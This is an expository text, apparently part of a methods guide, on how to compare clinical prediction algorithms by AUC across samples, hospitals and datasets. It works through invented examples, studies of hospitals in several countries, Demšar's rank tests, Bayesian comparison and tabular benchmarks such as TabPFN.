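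XGBoost leads logistic regression by 0.02 in AUC when both are trained on unchecked diagnoses, but the two tie when trained on checked ones. If this held up, XGBoost's advantage would come from tolerating wrong diagnoses in training rather than from finding patterns that logistic regression can't represent. To support that reading, the researcher has to test all nine models against the checked diagnoses. Otherwise the last column would differ from the others partly because the test had changed.

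These percentages depend on which algorithms and versions of the data the researcher included. Adding a very poor algorithm would raise the algorithms' share, and dropping the four-predictor version would lower the data's share. With only one AUC per cell, the interaction cannot be separated from chance variation unless the researcher repeats the experiment on different training samples.

*TabReliBench* (2026) used this kind of analysis to compare tabular foundation models and found that most of the variation in scores came from differences between datasets. The comparison was not specific to medicine. Some datasets are harder to predict than others, so the result does not show that better data would have helped more than a better model. The interaction between model and dataset matters more for ranking the models. It was larger for coverage errors, which concern how often a model's prediction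 interval contains the true value, so a model that did well on this measure on one dataset was less likely to do well on another.

In such an experiment, measured performance varies by chance with both the development sample and the validation sample. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) uses simulation to estimate how much of the variance comes from each, over a grid of sizes for both. The shares differed considerably from one performance measure to another. A research team could use them to decide whether additional patients would be more useful for training or for testing.

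A learning curve shows whether a gap depends on the amount of training data. The analyst trains each algorithm on random subsets of increasing size and tests every model on the same held-out patients. These figures are also invented.

| Training patients (events) | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (40) | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 400 (80) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 800 (160) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,600 (320) | 0.77 | 0.79 |

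A study with 400 patients would rank logistic regression first and one with 1,600 would rank XGBoost first, and each ranking would be correct for its sample size. Logistic regression's AUC has levelled off while XGBoost's is still rising, which suggests that the regression model lacks a nonlinear effect or interaction that XGBoost needs several hundred events to learn. Each point on the learning curve should be an average over many subsets. The curve can't extend beyond the available data, so a study with 400 patients can't show how the algorithms would rank with 1,600.

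Ablation tests a claim about design directly, by removing one component at a time. To test whether boosting wins because it finds interactions, the analyst can restrict every tree to a single split. The sum of these trees can fit any curve for each predictor, but can't represent an interaction between two predictors. If the AUC stays the same, interactions were not the reason for the lead. For a random forest, the analyst can let every split consider all the predictors, which removes the random selection of predictors that Breiman introduced.

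The same test also works in reverse, by adding to the regression what it lacks. Suppose plain logistic regression has an AUC of 0.760 and XGBoost has 0.787. Splines for age and albumin raise the regression to 0.775, and yes-or-no predictors for missing laboratory values raise it to 0.785. Curved relationships and missing values therefore explain almost the whole gap. The hypertension study's explanation could be tested this way too. If the relationships really are log-linear, splines should add nothing.

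Each step's contribution can depend on the order of the steps, because a spline and a missing-value predictor may improve predictions for some of the same patients. Running the steps in both orders shows how much they overlap. Sample size is a bigger obstacle, because each contribution is itself a small difference between two AUCs. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a contribution of 0.01 takes about 610 events among the test patients, even if the two models' AUCs have a correlation of 0.95.

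## Whether a ranking from one hospital holds at another

Even with clean data, equal tuning and thousands of events, no interval from a single-site study includes the uncertainty about how the AUC gap would change at another hospital. DeLong's test, the corrected t-test and SHARP all estimate how much the gap would change with a different sample of patients from the same population. In a single-site study, that population is the patients one hospital admitted over a few years, as its staff measured, treated and coded them.

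The gap that researchers observe at a hospital has three parts:

observed gap = average gap over all hospitals + this hospital's deviation from that average + sampling error

The intervals described so far account only for sampling error. Adding patients from the same hospital reduces that error but doesn't change how far the hospital deviates from the average across hospitals. The between-site standard deviation, τ, is the typical size of these deviations. Estimating τ requires more than one hospital, just as estimating how much patients vary requires more than one patient.

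### What differs between hospitals

Most differences between hospitals change every model's AUC, but they change the order of two models only if one depends more than the other on whatever differs.

Case mix, the blend of patients a hospital sees, can do this without any change in the disease. In the earlier example, 1,000 patients fall into three groups, with risks of 40%, 15% and 5%. Model A separates the high-risk group from everyone else but doesn't distinguish middle from low. Model B separates the low-risk group from everyone else but doesn't distinguish high from middle. Both have an AUC of 0.696. A referral centre might instead have 600 high-risk patients, 400 middle-risk patients and no low-risk ones. There, A would have an AUC of 0.643 and B would have 0.500. Even a model that orders all three groups correctly would fall from 0.755 to 0.643.

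Outcome definitions can depend on local resources. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models came from many institutions and did much worse at a single new site, but the same method worked well there after retraining. The likely reason is that admission to intensive care depends on free beds, staffing and local protocols as well as on illness. A flexible algorithm can gain part of its lead by learning one hospital's admission rules in detail, and that part won't carry over to other hospitals. Sometimes datasets with the same outcome label record different diseases. Shaabeth and Lafta (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Data Source Heterogeneity*, compared algorithms on three "stroke" datasets, but one was a relabelled coronary heart disease dataset and another was the unverified Kaggle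 dataset. Differences between such datasets are weak evidence of differences between hospitals.

A difference in how two hospitals measure a variable can change one algorithm's AUC but not another's. Suppose one laboratory's albumin readings are 3 g/L higher than another's for every patient. In a logistic regression with a linear term for albumin, every patient's log-odds shift by the same amount, so the AUC stays the same even though the predicted risks are now wrong. In a tree that splits at 35 g/L, some patients move to the other branch, so a forest's AUC can fall. In *Combining mass spectrometry and machine learning models*, XGBoost models that predict antibiotic resistance had AUCs of 0.792 to 0.860 at their own Italian centres and generally lower AUCs at the others. Instrument calibration and local epidemiology are possible reasons for the difference.

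Hospitals also differ in what they record. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, used intensive care data from Dresden and from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Lactate was missing for 40% of patients in Boston and 0.3% in Dresden, while respiratory rate was missing for 0.2% in Boston and 42% in Dresden. Treating a missing lactate value as a good sign could help an algorithm in Boston but hardly at all in Dresden.

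Treatment policy can create patterns that only some algorithms capture. If surgeons at one hospital operate only on patients under 75, and patients who don't have the operation die more often, the risk of death jumps at 75. A decision tree captures this jump, which a regression with a linear term for age misses. The tree's lead may shrink or reverse at a hospital with a different age limit. These changes can all occur within one hospital over time, as it adopts new drugs, laboratory equipment and record systems.

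### Four kinds of test set

| Design | Test patients | Differences it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Same hospital, same years | None between places or periods |
| Split by time | Same hospital, later years | Changes in that hospital's patients and practices |
| External validation | A hospital that supplied no training data | All differences between the two settings, taken together |
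| Internal-external validation | Each hospital in turn, with training on all the others | Variation across the hospitals in the dataset |

A model that does well on later patients at the same hospital can still have a much lower AUC at other hospitals. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) describes a neural network trained on the Boston hospital's patients from 2008 to 2016. Its AUC for predicting death in hospital was 0.896 on that hospital's patients from 2020 to 2022, but 0.809 across 205 other American hospitals in the eICU database. The drop of 0.087 is about eight to twelve times the 0.007 to 0.011 by which gradient boosting beat the network in Boston.

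A study can use data from several hospitals without testing whether its results hold at a new one. *ARMD-Predict (2026)* first trained a model to predict antibiotic resistance using only Stanford data. Its AUC for vancomycin was 0.838 at Stanford and 0.738 at another hospital, the largest fall shown. The paper then trained on data from all four hospitals and tested on other patients from the same four. As it notes, those results do not measure performance at a hospital absent from training.

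Internal-external validation tests whether a ranking holds at other hospitals similar to those in the dataset. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* left out each of four hospitals in turn. The AUC of its logistic regression fell only from 0.769 on the training patients to 0.753, but all four hospitals are in one city. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression (2025)* uses a more demanding test, leaving out each of six databases in turn and keeping three more out of training altogether.

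### The breast cancer study

In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Disease-Free Survival in Breast Cancer*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of predicting recurrence, spread or death after surgery. They randomly divided 1,231 patients from a hospital in Zhenjiang, China, into training and internal validation sets, and used 304 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research database, for external validation. The time-dependent AUCs below measure how well a model separates patients who have an event within five years from those who do not.

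| Method | Training (861) | Internal validation (370) | External validation (304) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.840 | 0.822 | 0.762 |
| LightGBM | 0.836 | 0.827 | 0.756 |
| CoxBoost | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.749 |
| Random survival forest | 0.807 | 0.790 | 0.735 |
| Survival support vector machine | 0.781 | 0.794 | 0.694 |
| Cox regression | 0.766 | 0.787 | 0.716 |

XGBoost's AUC fell by 0.060 from internal to external validation. The gap between XGBoost and LightGBM was only about 0.005 in both cohorts, and the two swapped order. The three boosting methods remained the top three, but the support vector machine fell from fourth to last. XGBoost's lead over Cox regression, the conventional method, was 0.035 internally and 0.046 externally.

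The 0.060 fall in XGBoost's AUC is uncertain. Its external AUC has a 95% interval of 0.661 to 0.856, so its standard error is about 0.05, and the fall is only about one standard error of the difference between the two cohorts' AUCs. The AUCs of all six methods fell by 0.055 to 0.100, but these falls are not independent evidence, because all six methods used the same 304 patients.

Nearly all the listed differences apply here. In the external cohort, 71% of patients had a mastectomy, compared with 15% in the training set. Median follow-up was 49 months instead of 121. The hospital measured two proteins, Ki-67 and P53, by staining tissue, while the external data had only the activity of the corresponding genes. Menopausal status may also be miscoded. The external cohort had 126 patients aged 60 or over, but the published table lists only 90 as menopausal, which is hardly possible unless the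 labels are reversed. If they are reversed in just one cohort, the predictor's effect was reversed in external validation. A single external cohort cannot show which of these differences affected the results.

### Predicting the gap at a new hospital

With data from several hospitals, researchers can estimate τ and use it to predict the AUC gap at the next one. In this invented example, they test two fixed models built elsewhere at five hospitals with about 240 events each.

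| Hospital (invented data) | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Gap | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.780 | 0.815 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.840 | 0.850 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| C | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| D | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| E | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.020 | 0.008 |

1. The average gap is 0.020.
2. The squared deviations from this average add up to 0.00065. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.000163.
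3. Part of that variance is sampling error, 0.008² = 0.000064. Subtracting it leaves τ² = 0.000099, so τ is about 0.010.
4. The standard error of the average gap is √(0.000163/5) = 0.0057.
5. The gap at a new hospital has a standard deviation of √(τ² + 0.0057²) = 0.0115.

With five hospitals, a 95% interval extends 2.78 of these units on each side (from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom). The confidence interval for the average gap is 0.004 to 0.036, and the prediction interval for the gap at a new hospital is −0.012 to 0.052. XGBoost is better on average, but logistic regression has roughly an 8% chance of being better at the next hospital. When the standard errors differ between hospitals, a random-effects meta-analysis does the same calculation with weights.

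A paper from hospital A alone would report an interval of 0.019 to 0.051, which excludes the gaps observed at B and D. If τ were known from elsewhere to be 0.010, an interval for a new hospital would have to allow for both A's deviation from the average and the new hospital's. It would then extend 0.032 on each side instead of 0.016. Even with unlimited patients at A, it would extend 0.028 on each side.

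Five hospitals give a rough estimate of τ, the standard deviation of the AUC gap across hospitals. Two hospitals give almost no information about τ, so the t multiplier for the 95% interval rises from 2.78 to 12.7. In internal-external validation, the training sets also overlap, so the gaps are not fully independent and the interval is somewhat too narrow.

### Several algorithms at several sites

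*Machine learning algorithms performed no better than regression models for prognostication* (Gravesteijn, Nieboer and colleagues, 2020) is the most cited comparison of this kind. It used three kinds of regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network and gradient boosting to predict outcomes six months after a brain injury. The data came from 15 studies with 11,022 patients in total. Gravesteijn and colleagues trained each algorithm on 14 studies and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every study. For predictions of death, differences between studies accounted for 97% of the variation in AUC and differences between algorithms for 2%.

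The 97% is compatible with a stable order. If all seven algorithms lost 0.10 at the same site, the site would account for nearly all the variation and the ranking would not change. Stability depends on the remaining variation, here about 1%, which includes changes in the gaps between algorithms. The random forest was last or tied for last in random cross-validation, on the left-out studies and in a separate, more recent cohort. But gradient boosting's lead over logistic regression was 0.01 in random cross-validation, disappeared on the left-out studies, where both scored 0.81, and was 0.01 again in the recent cohort. The regressions had no nonlinear terms. There were also only eleven predictors, so the result is weak evidence about how the algorithms would rank with more.

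The order was less stable in a newer study that included TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. In *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026) trained five algorithms separately at five Brazilian hospitals to predict deaths from covid-19.

| Hospital (deaths) | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
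| 1 (10%) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 2 (7%) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 (42%) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 4 (15%) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 5 (61%) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

TabPFN was first or tied for first at four hospitals and last at the other. In a two-way analysis of variance of these 25 AUCs, differences between hospitals account for 95% of the variation, differences between algorithms for 0.6%, and changes in the gaps between algorithms from one hospital to another for about 4%. Some of that 4% is surely noise from the small number of deaths in the test sets. If each test set held 30% of a hospital's patients, hospital 4's included about 11 deaths and hospital 2's about 28.

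Every algorithm had an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86 on the combined data from all the hospitals, compared with an average of 0.80 across the 25 local AUCs. But death rates differ so much between hospitals that ranking patients by their hospital's death rate alone would give an AUC of 0.76. Laboratory values and gaps in the records can reveal the hospital indirectly, so the higher combined AUCs may partly reflect differences between hospitals. A multi-site study should therefore calculate AUCs within each hospital and then combine them.

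Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho also retrained the algorithms within five clusters of similar patients. In one cluster, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.75 while the other algorithms were near 0.85. This would be direct evidence that case mix can change the ranking, but copies of test patients may have leaked into the training folds. The clusters contain 4,384 records in total, about half of them deaths, whereas only 28% of the 4,377 original patients died. The cluster numbers match the training set after oversampling.

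Bohlen and colleagues compared six algorithms for predicting deaths, long stays and readmissions at hospitals in Dresden and Boston. When models were trained and tested at the same hospital, XGBoost predicted deaths best at both sites. Its AUC was 0.005 and 0.009 higher than that of an explainable boosting machine, which fits a separate curve for each predictor and adds them up. When models were tested on the other hospital's patients, the explainable boosting machine or logistic regression was best for every outcome, in both directions. For deaths, the site mattered more than the algorithm, since each model's AUC fell by 0.06 to 0.12 at the other hospital. The significance tests treat the 25 overlapping evaluations of each model as independent. The advantage of simpler models is well documented for this pair of hospitals but remains a hypothesis for others.

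Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models at the Boston hospital and tested them on its later patients and at 204 eICU hospitals. The study compared sets of predictors instead of algorithms, but its results give some idea of how big a gap has to be to hold at other hospitals.

| Added predictors | AUC gain in Boston | AUC gain in eICU | Larger hospitals where predictions improved |
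|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in vital signs and laboratory values | 0.022 | 0.029 | 91% of 79 |
| Timing and frequency of measurements | 0.005 | −0.001 | 57% of 79 |

The last column uses log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, instead of AUC. Pike calculated the eICU intervals by resampling whole hospitals rather than patients. The timing predictors had no clear effect when every patient was weighted equally, but they made predictions significantly worse when every hospital was weighted equally. They helped when he trained models within eICU, so the timing information was useful there, but what the models learned from it in Boston did not transfer.

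Other results fit this pattern. In *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, the best forecasting method had about a third of the error of the worst, and all five methods kept the same order across ten left-out hospitals. In *Perioperative machine learning models with SHAP interpretation for predicting adverse outcomes*, tree methods beat logistic regression in every cohort, including the external one, but random forest and XGBoost never differed significantly. By contrast, *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* tested brain-scan models on each of 17 left-out sites, and three of its four conventional algorithms each had the highest AUC at one or more of the first four sites.

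Sometimes algorithms predict little better than chance on patients from a new source, which leaves no meaningful ranking to transfer. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict which of 1,513 patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks. It reported balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, for which chance is 0.50. A penalised regression averaged 0.72 on the patients it was trained on, 0.60 in cross-validation within a trial, and 0.54 on other trials. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54. Random forest showed the same pattern, so the choice of test patients mattered much more than the choice of algorithm.

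Chekroud and colleagues suggested that the trials differed too much. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argued that using too many predictors was enough to explain the failure. They mixed patients from 18 trials, so training and test sets no longer differed by trial, and used 33 predictors instead of 217. Random forest reached 0.61 and penalised regression 0.58. Adding simulated predictors with no information lowered these to 0.53 and 0.54. Their explanation is a convincing alternative, but it doesn't rule out differences between trials, since moderate differences could go undetected in the smaller trials. The reversed order of the scores also shows that the ranking of two algorithms can depend on how many useless predictors a researcher includes.

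### Choosing a model for one hospital

A hospital choosing between fixed models for its own patients needs to know, in principle, only which one works best locally. A valid comparison on enough recent local patients is more relevant to that choice than an average over other hospitals. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* reports that three Dutch hospitals already use a readmission model trained on each hospital's own data, but that local training is slow, costly and difficult for hospitals with little data.

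Training a local model takes fewer patients than comparing two models. In Dresden, adding the Boston data stopped helping once logistic regression had about 500 local patients, the explainable boosting machine 1,250 and XGBoost 4,250. At Dresden's death rate of 5.7%, those samples would include about 28, 71 and 242 deaths. Detecting an AUC gap of 0.02 requires roughly 300 deaths in the test set alone, assuming the correlation of 0.90 used earlier.

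A small hospital therefore learns more from other hospitals than from its own comparison. For example, a hospital with 17 events in its test set might find logistic regression ahead by 0.03, with a standard error of 0.03. Based on the five invented hospitals, the predicted lead for XGBoost is 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.0115. If each figure is weighted by the inverse of its variance, the local result gets 13% of the weight and the combined estimate puts XGBoost ahead by 0.014. With 240 local events and a standard error of 0.008, the local result would get 67% of the weight.

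A local comparison uses data from past patients, but the hospital will use the model on future ones. The hospital should therefore test on its most recent patients and repeat the comparison when its practices change. Even then, the comparison supports only the hospital's own decision. If the hospital publishes the ranking as advice for others, it is making a claim about hospitals where it has not tested the algorithms.

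## What it takes to rank algorithms across datasets

Comparing algorithms at several hospitals shows whether their ranking holds for one clinical task. A general claim, such as that random forests beat logistic regression on clinical data, also covers other diseases, outcomes and predictors. To support such a claim, researchers need to know how the AUC gap varies between datasets, and each dataset provides only one observation of that gap, even if it has a million patients.

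Suppose the true AUC gap between two algorithms varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the estimate of the gap on each dataset has a standard error of 0.01. An estimate of the average gap from one dataset then has a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.01²) = 0.032. Unlimited patients in that dataset would reduce this only to 0.030, while ten datasets of the original size would reduce it to 0.010. As with hospitals, a single dataset gives no estimate of how much the gap varies between datasets.

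### Ranks instead of averages

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) describes the standard procedure in machine learning for comparing algorithms across datasets. It needs only one reliable AUC per algorithm and dataset, which can come from cross-validation. Dependence between folds invalidates many tests on single datasets, but it doesn't invalidate this one, because the test uses only the average over the folds and estimates uncertainty from differences between datasets that share no patients.

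Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, the decision tree program that did badly in Bradley's study. One version has fixed settings. The others tune m (the smallest number of patients allowed in a final group), cf (which controls how much of the tree the program prunes) or both. The table gives each version's AUC on the seven medical datasets of the 14, with its rank on that dataset in brackets.

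| Dataset | Both tuned | m tuned | cf tuned | Fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.569 (4) | 0.591 (2) | 0.590 (3) | 0.599 (1) |
| Breast cancer, Wisconsin | 0.967 (3) | 0.971 (1) | 0.968 (2) | 0.954 (4) |
| Liver disorders | 0.685 (1) | 0.668 (2) | 0.609 (4) | 0.661 (3) |
| Lung cancer | 0.625 (1) | 0.583 (2.5) | 0.563 (4) | 0.583 (2.5) |
| Lymphography | 0.875 (1) | 0.838 (3) | 0.866 (2) | 0.775 (4) |
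| Primary tumour | 0.962 (2.5) | 0.962 (2.5) | 0.965 (1) | 0.940 (4) |
| Rheumatism | 0.669 (1) | 0.666 (2) | 0.614 (4) | 0.619 (3) |
| Average rank | 1.93 | 2.14 | 2.86 | 3.07 |

1. Rank the k algorithms on each of the N datasets, with tied algorithms sharing the average of their ranks.
2. Average each algorithm's ranks. If all four versions were equally good, each would be expected to average 2.5.
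3. Use the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain.
4. If they do, use a post-hoc test to find out which algorithms differ.

The Friedman statistic is

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [sum of squared average ranks − k(k + 1)²/4]

For the seven medical datasets, the squared average ranks add up to 25.91, so χ² = 4.2 × 0.91 = 3.81. Demšar recommends converting this into a less conservative statistic,

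F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²)

which is 1.33 here. Significance at the 5% level requires 3.16, so these seven datasets do not show that tuning matters.

With all 14 datasets, the average ranks are almost the same (1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14), but F is 3.69 and the threshold falls to 2.85. The versions therefore differ significantly. The usual post-hoc test, the Nemenyi test, compares every pair and requires two average ranks to differ by at least

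critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

where q is 2.569 for four algorithms. The critical difference is 1.25, and the best and worst versions differ by only 1.18. So the Friedman test finds that some versions differ, but the Nemenyi test cannot tell which. If the researcher had planned only to compare each tuned version with the fixed one, there would be three comparisons instead of six. The critical difference would then be 1.16, and the version with both settings tuned would be significantly better. As with the ten classifiers for endometrial cancer, the result depends on which comparisons the researcher planned.

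For comparing two algorithms, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with one difference per dataset instead of one per fold. Tuning m improves the AUC on five of the seven medical datasets, leaves it unchanged on one and reduces it on one. When the tie is dropped and the other six differences are ranked from smallest to largest, the one loss has rank 2. If tuning had no effect, all 64 patterns of wins and losses would be equally likely. Three of them have losses whose ranks add up to 2 or less, so the two-sided P-value is 2 × 3/64 = 0.09. With all 14 datasets, the P-value is about 0.01.

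Demšar prefers ranks to averages because a gap of 0.02 may not mean the same thing on different tasks, and because one extreme dataset can dominate an average. He makes an exception for related problems, such as databases on one disease from several institutions, so averaging AUC gaps over hospitals is reasonable.

Ranks have their own drawbacks. The Friedman test gives the same weight to a gap of 0.001 between second and third place on the Wisconsin data as to a gap of 0.063 between third and fourth on the lymphography data. The order of two algorithms can also depend on which others are included. Suppose A beats B on six datasets and B beats A on four, so A has the better average rank when only these two are compared. If three more algorithms are added that come last on the six datasets where A beats B but rank between B and A on the other four, A's average rank becomes (6 × 1 + 4 × 5)/10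 = 2.6 and B's becomes (6 × 2 + 4 × 1)/10 = 1.6. B is now ahead, although neither algorithm's AUCs have changed. The Wilcoxon test avoids this problem because it uses only the results of the two algorithms being compared.

Researchers sometimes count only the datasets on which one algorithm won significantly. Demšar argues against this with an extreme case. If A beats B on all 1,000 independent datasets but never significantly, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Several small clinical studies that each report "no significant difference" can therefore together provide good evidence of a difference, as long as researchers combine the AUC gaps themselves rather than the results of the significance tests.

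### Too few datasets, and whose datasets

With five datasets, the Wilcoxon test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, because even if one algorithm wins on all five, the two-sided P-value is 2/32 = 0.06. When comparing four algorithms, the Nemenyi test needs 88 datasets to detect a difference of half a place in average rank.

*A Comparative Performance Evaluation of Classification Algorithms for Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Tama and Lim, 2020) ranked 25 classifiers on 14 clinical datasets. A variant of random forest called cforest came first, followed by two simple linear methods (linear discriminant analysis and a generalised linear model), ordinary random forest and a Gaussian process classifier. By Demšar's formula, the critical difference in average rank for 25 algorithms and 14 datasets is about ten places, so a classifier with an average rank of 6 would be statistically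 indistinguishable from one with an average rank of 15. The order of the top five is therefore very weak evidence that any one of them is better than another.

The 14 datasets also provide less independent information than 14 unrelated datasets would. Four are about diabetes, three about breast cancer and three about heart disease. All three breast cancer datasets come from Wisconsin, and one of the heart datasets (Statlog) draws on the same Cleveland patients as another. Tama and Lim ran every classifier with default settings, which favours those that need little tuning. They also let some algorithms fill in missing values but dropped patients with missing values for the others, so two algorithms could have used different patients from the same dataset.

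A P-value over datasets assumes that they are a random sample from some population. Nobody draws clinical datasets at random. Researchers use what is public, small enough to handle and already clean, so the result describes datasets of that kind. Demšar simulated how much the choice can matter. He repeatedly drew ten datasets from a collection of 40, with the probability of drawing a dataset proportional to

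1/(1 + e^(−kd))

where d is algorithm A's lead in accuracy on that dataset and k sets the strength of the bias. With k = 0, every dataset is equally likely. With k = 15, a dataset on which A leads by 0.10 is e^1.5 = 4.5 times as likely to enter the study as one on which A trails by 0.10. The more biased the selection, the more often the tests declared A better. Doing this deliberately would be cheating, as Demšar notes, but the same thing happens innocently when the inventor of a method tests it on the kind of data that inspired it.

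### The probability that a difference is negligible

A test of whether the average gap is zero doesn't show whether the gap is large enough to matter or how likely it is to hold on the next dataset. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), Corani, Benavoli and colleagues developed a Bayesian model that addresses both.

The two-level model assumes that each dataset has its own true gap, and that these gaps follow a bell-shaped distribution with an unknown centre, spread and heaviness of tails. The fold results from each dataset scatter around that dataset's true gap, with the same correlation between folds that the corrected t-test assumes. The analyst uses the observed results to calculate how probable each combination of centre and spread is. Datasets with noisy results have less influence, and the model pulls their estimated gaps towards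 the centre.

The analyst then chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. Corani and colleagues used −0.01 to 0.01 in accuracy, and stressed that no choice is uniquely correct. The analysis gives the probabilities that A is better by more than this limit, that B is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

In this invented example, the accuracy gap over 36 datasets has a mean of 0.007 and a standard deviation of 0.018. The standard error of the mean is 0.018/√36 = 0.003, so the mean gap is significantly above zero. Assuming normal distributions and little prior information, the probabilities are roughly as follows.

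| | B better by over 0.01 | Practically equivalent | A better by over 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all such datasets | under 1% | 84% | 16% |
| The next dataset | 18% | 39% | 43% |

The averages are very probably equivalent for practical purposes, even though a test finds a significant difference between them. But the next dataset is more likely than not to show a difference that matters, in one direction or the other. A hospital about to analyse new data needs the estimate for the next dataset, while most rankings report something closer to the comparison of averages.

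*Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on these methods, also uses a model to predict the result on the next dataset. It analysed ten runs of tenfold cross-validation on each of 54 datasets, or 5,400 results per comparison, in about three minutes on an ordinary computer, so computing time is not an obstacle. But the model assumes a value for the correlation between folds, and its prediction applies only if the next dataset resembles the earlier ones, so a collection made up mostly of public diabetes datasets would provide little evidence about results in intensive care.

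*Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) used both Demšar's procedure and a Bayesian analysis. Random forest, gradient boosting and a support vector machine with a curved boundary performed best. Demšar's procedure found no significant difference between the three, which alone would not show that they are equivalent. The Bayesian analysis found that any differences in their error rates were very probably below 0.0112, the study's threshold for practical relevance.

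### What large comparisons have found

*Random forest versus logistic regression* (Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix, 2018) is the best-known comparison of the two methods. It compared random forest with default settings to plain logistic regression on 243 datasets from many fields. Random forest had the higher accuracy on about 69% of the datasets, and its AUC was 0.041 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.031 to 0.053).

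The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.0056, and multiplying by √243 gives a standard deviation between datasets of about 0.09, twice the average gap. Part of this variation is sampling error within small datasets. With this much variation, a study would need about 40 datasets for 80% power to detect an average lead of 0.041. The sign of the gap on a single dataset is weak evidence about the average, since logistic regression was at least as accurate on nearly a third of the datasets.

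The average difference of 0.041 contrasts with the zero that Christodoulou and colleagues found in 2019 for clinical comparisons at low risk of bias. The two studies cover different kinds of datasets, so both results can be right. Clinical researchers tend to choose predictors they already know are related to the outcome, often in a roughly linear way, whereas a general collection of datasets includes tasks where plain regression fails badly. Couronné and colleagues noticed that their results depended on their criteria for including datasets.

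The strongest competitors on tables have since changed. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, was trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, so it can predict outcomes for the test patients in a new table without the usual fitting and tuning. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes it as designed for up to 10,000 rows and 500 predictors, a range that covers most clinical studies. It clearly beat boosted trees on the paper's benchmarks, averaging 0.939 on a normalised AUC scale, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the best competitor with default settings.

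That scale sets the worst method on each dataset to 0 and the best to 1, so a difference of 0.187 is 18.7% of the range between them. If the methods' AUCs on a dataset run from 0.83 to 0.85, that is an AUC difference of about 0.004 (0.187 × 0.02). Normalising gives every dataset equal weight, which is useful for ranking methods, but it removes the size of the AUC gaps.

*TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. They selected its 51 datasets by hand from more than a thousand, which avoids some of the problems of carelessly assembled collections. Boosted trees remained strong, neural networks caught up with enough computing time and averaging across several models, and foundation models did best on smaller datasets. TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating, a system from chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time,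 regardless of how small the winning margins are.

In November 2025, Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, reported that version 2.5 led the TabArena benchmark without tuning. It beat XGBoost with default settings on every classification dataset of up to 10,000 rows and 500 predictors, and on 87% of larger ones. This is good evidence that a foundation model should be included in any new comparison on a clinical table. It is weaker evidence of clinical benefit, because a win rate doesn't show the size of the gain, default XGBoost is a modest baseline, and few of these datasets come from hospitals. TabPFN also came last at one of the five Brazilian hospitals described earlier.

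### Very large clinical tables

Clinical tables with millions of patients should give flexible methods their best chance, because they leave almost no sampling error or overfitting. The largest such test is a September 2026 preprint on surgical complications. *Simple models match complex AI in surgery risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes several models trained on 4,995,670 operations from 2018 to 2022 and tested on 963,565 from 2024. Every model used the same 69 predictors, all known before surgery. The FT-Transformer, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each predictor based on the others, had the best AUC for all four outcomes, ranging from 0.755 to 0.955. Logistic regression's AUCs were 0.010 to 0.030 lower.

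Yesil reasonably concludes that the algorithm is not the bottleneck, but goes too far in claiming that for standard registry data "the ceiling has been reached". Another model with the same predictors did better than logistic regression on all four outcomes, so logistic regression cannot have reached the highest AUC that these predictors allow. A lead of 0.030 is also larger than most of the gaps clinical papers use to name a winner, and with this many patients it is very unlikely to be chance. However, the FT-Transformer did not differ significantly from a simpler neural network, and no model led on both AUC and the area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to finding rare events without false alarms. The four outcomes also come from one data source, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

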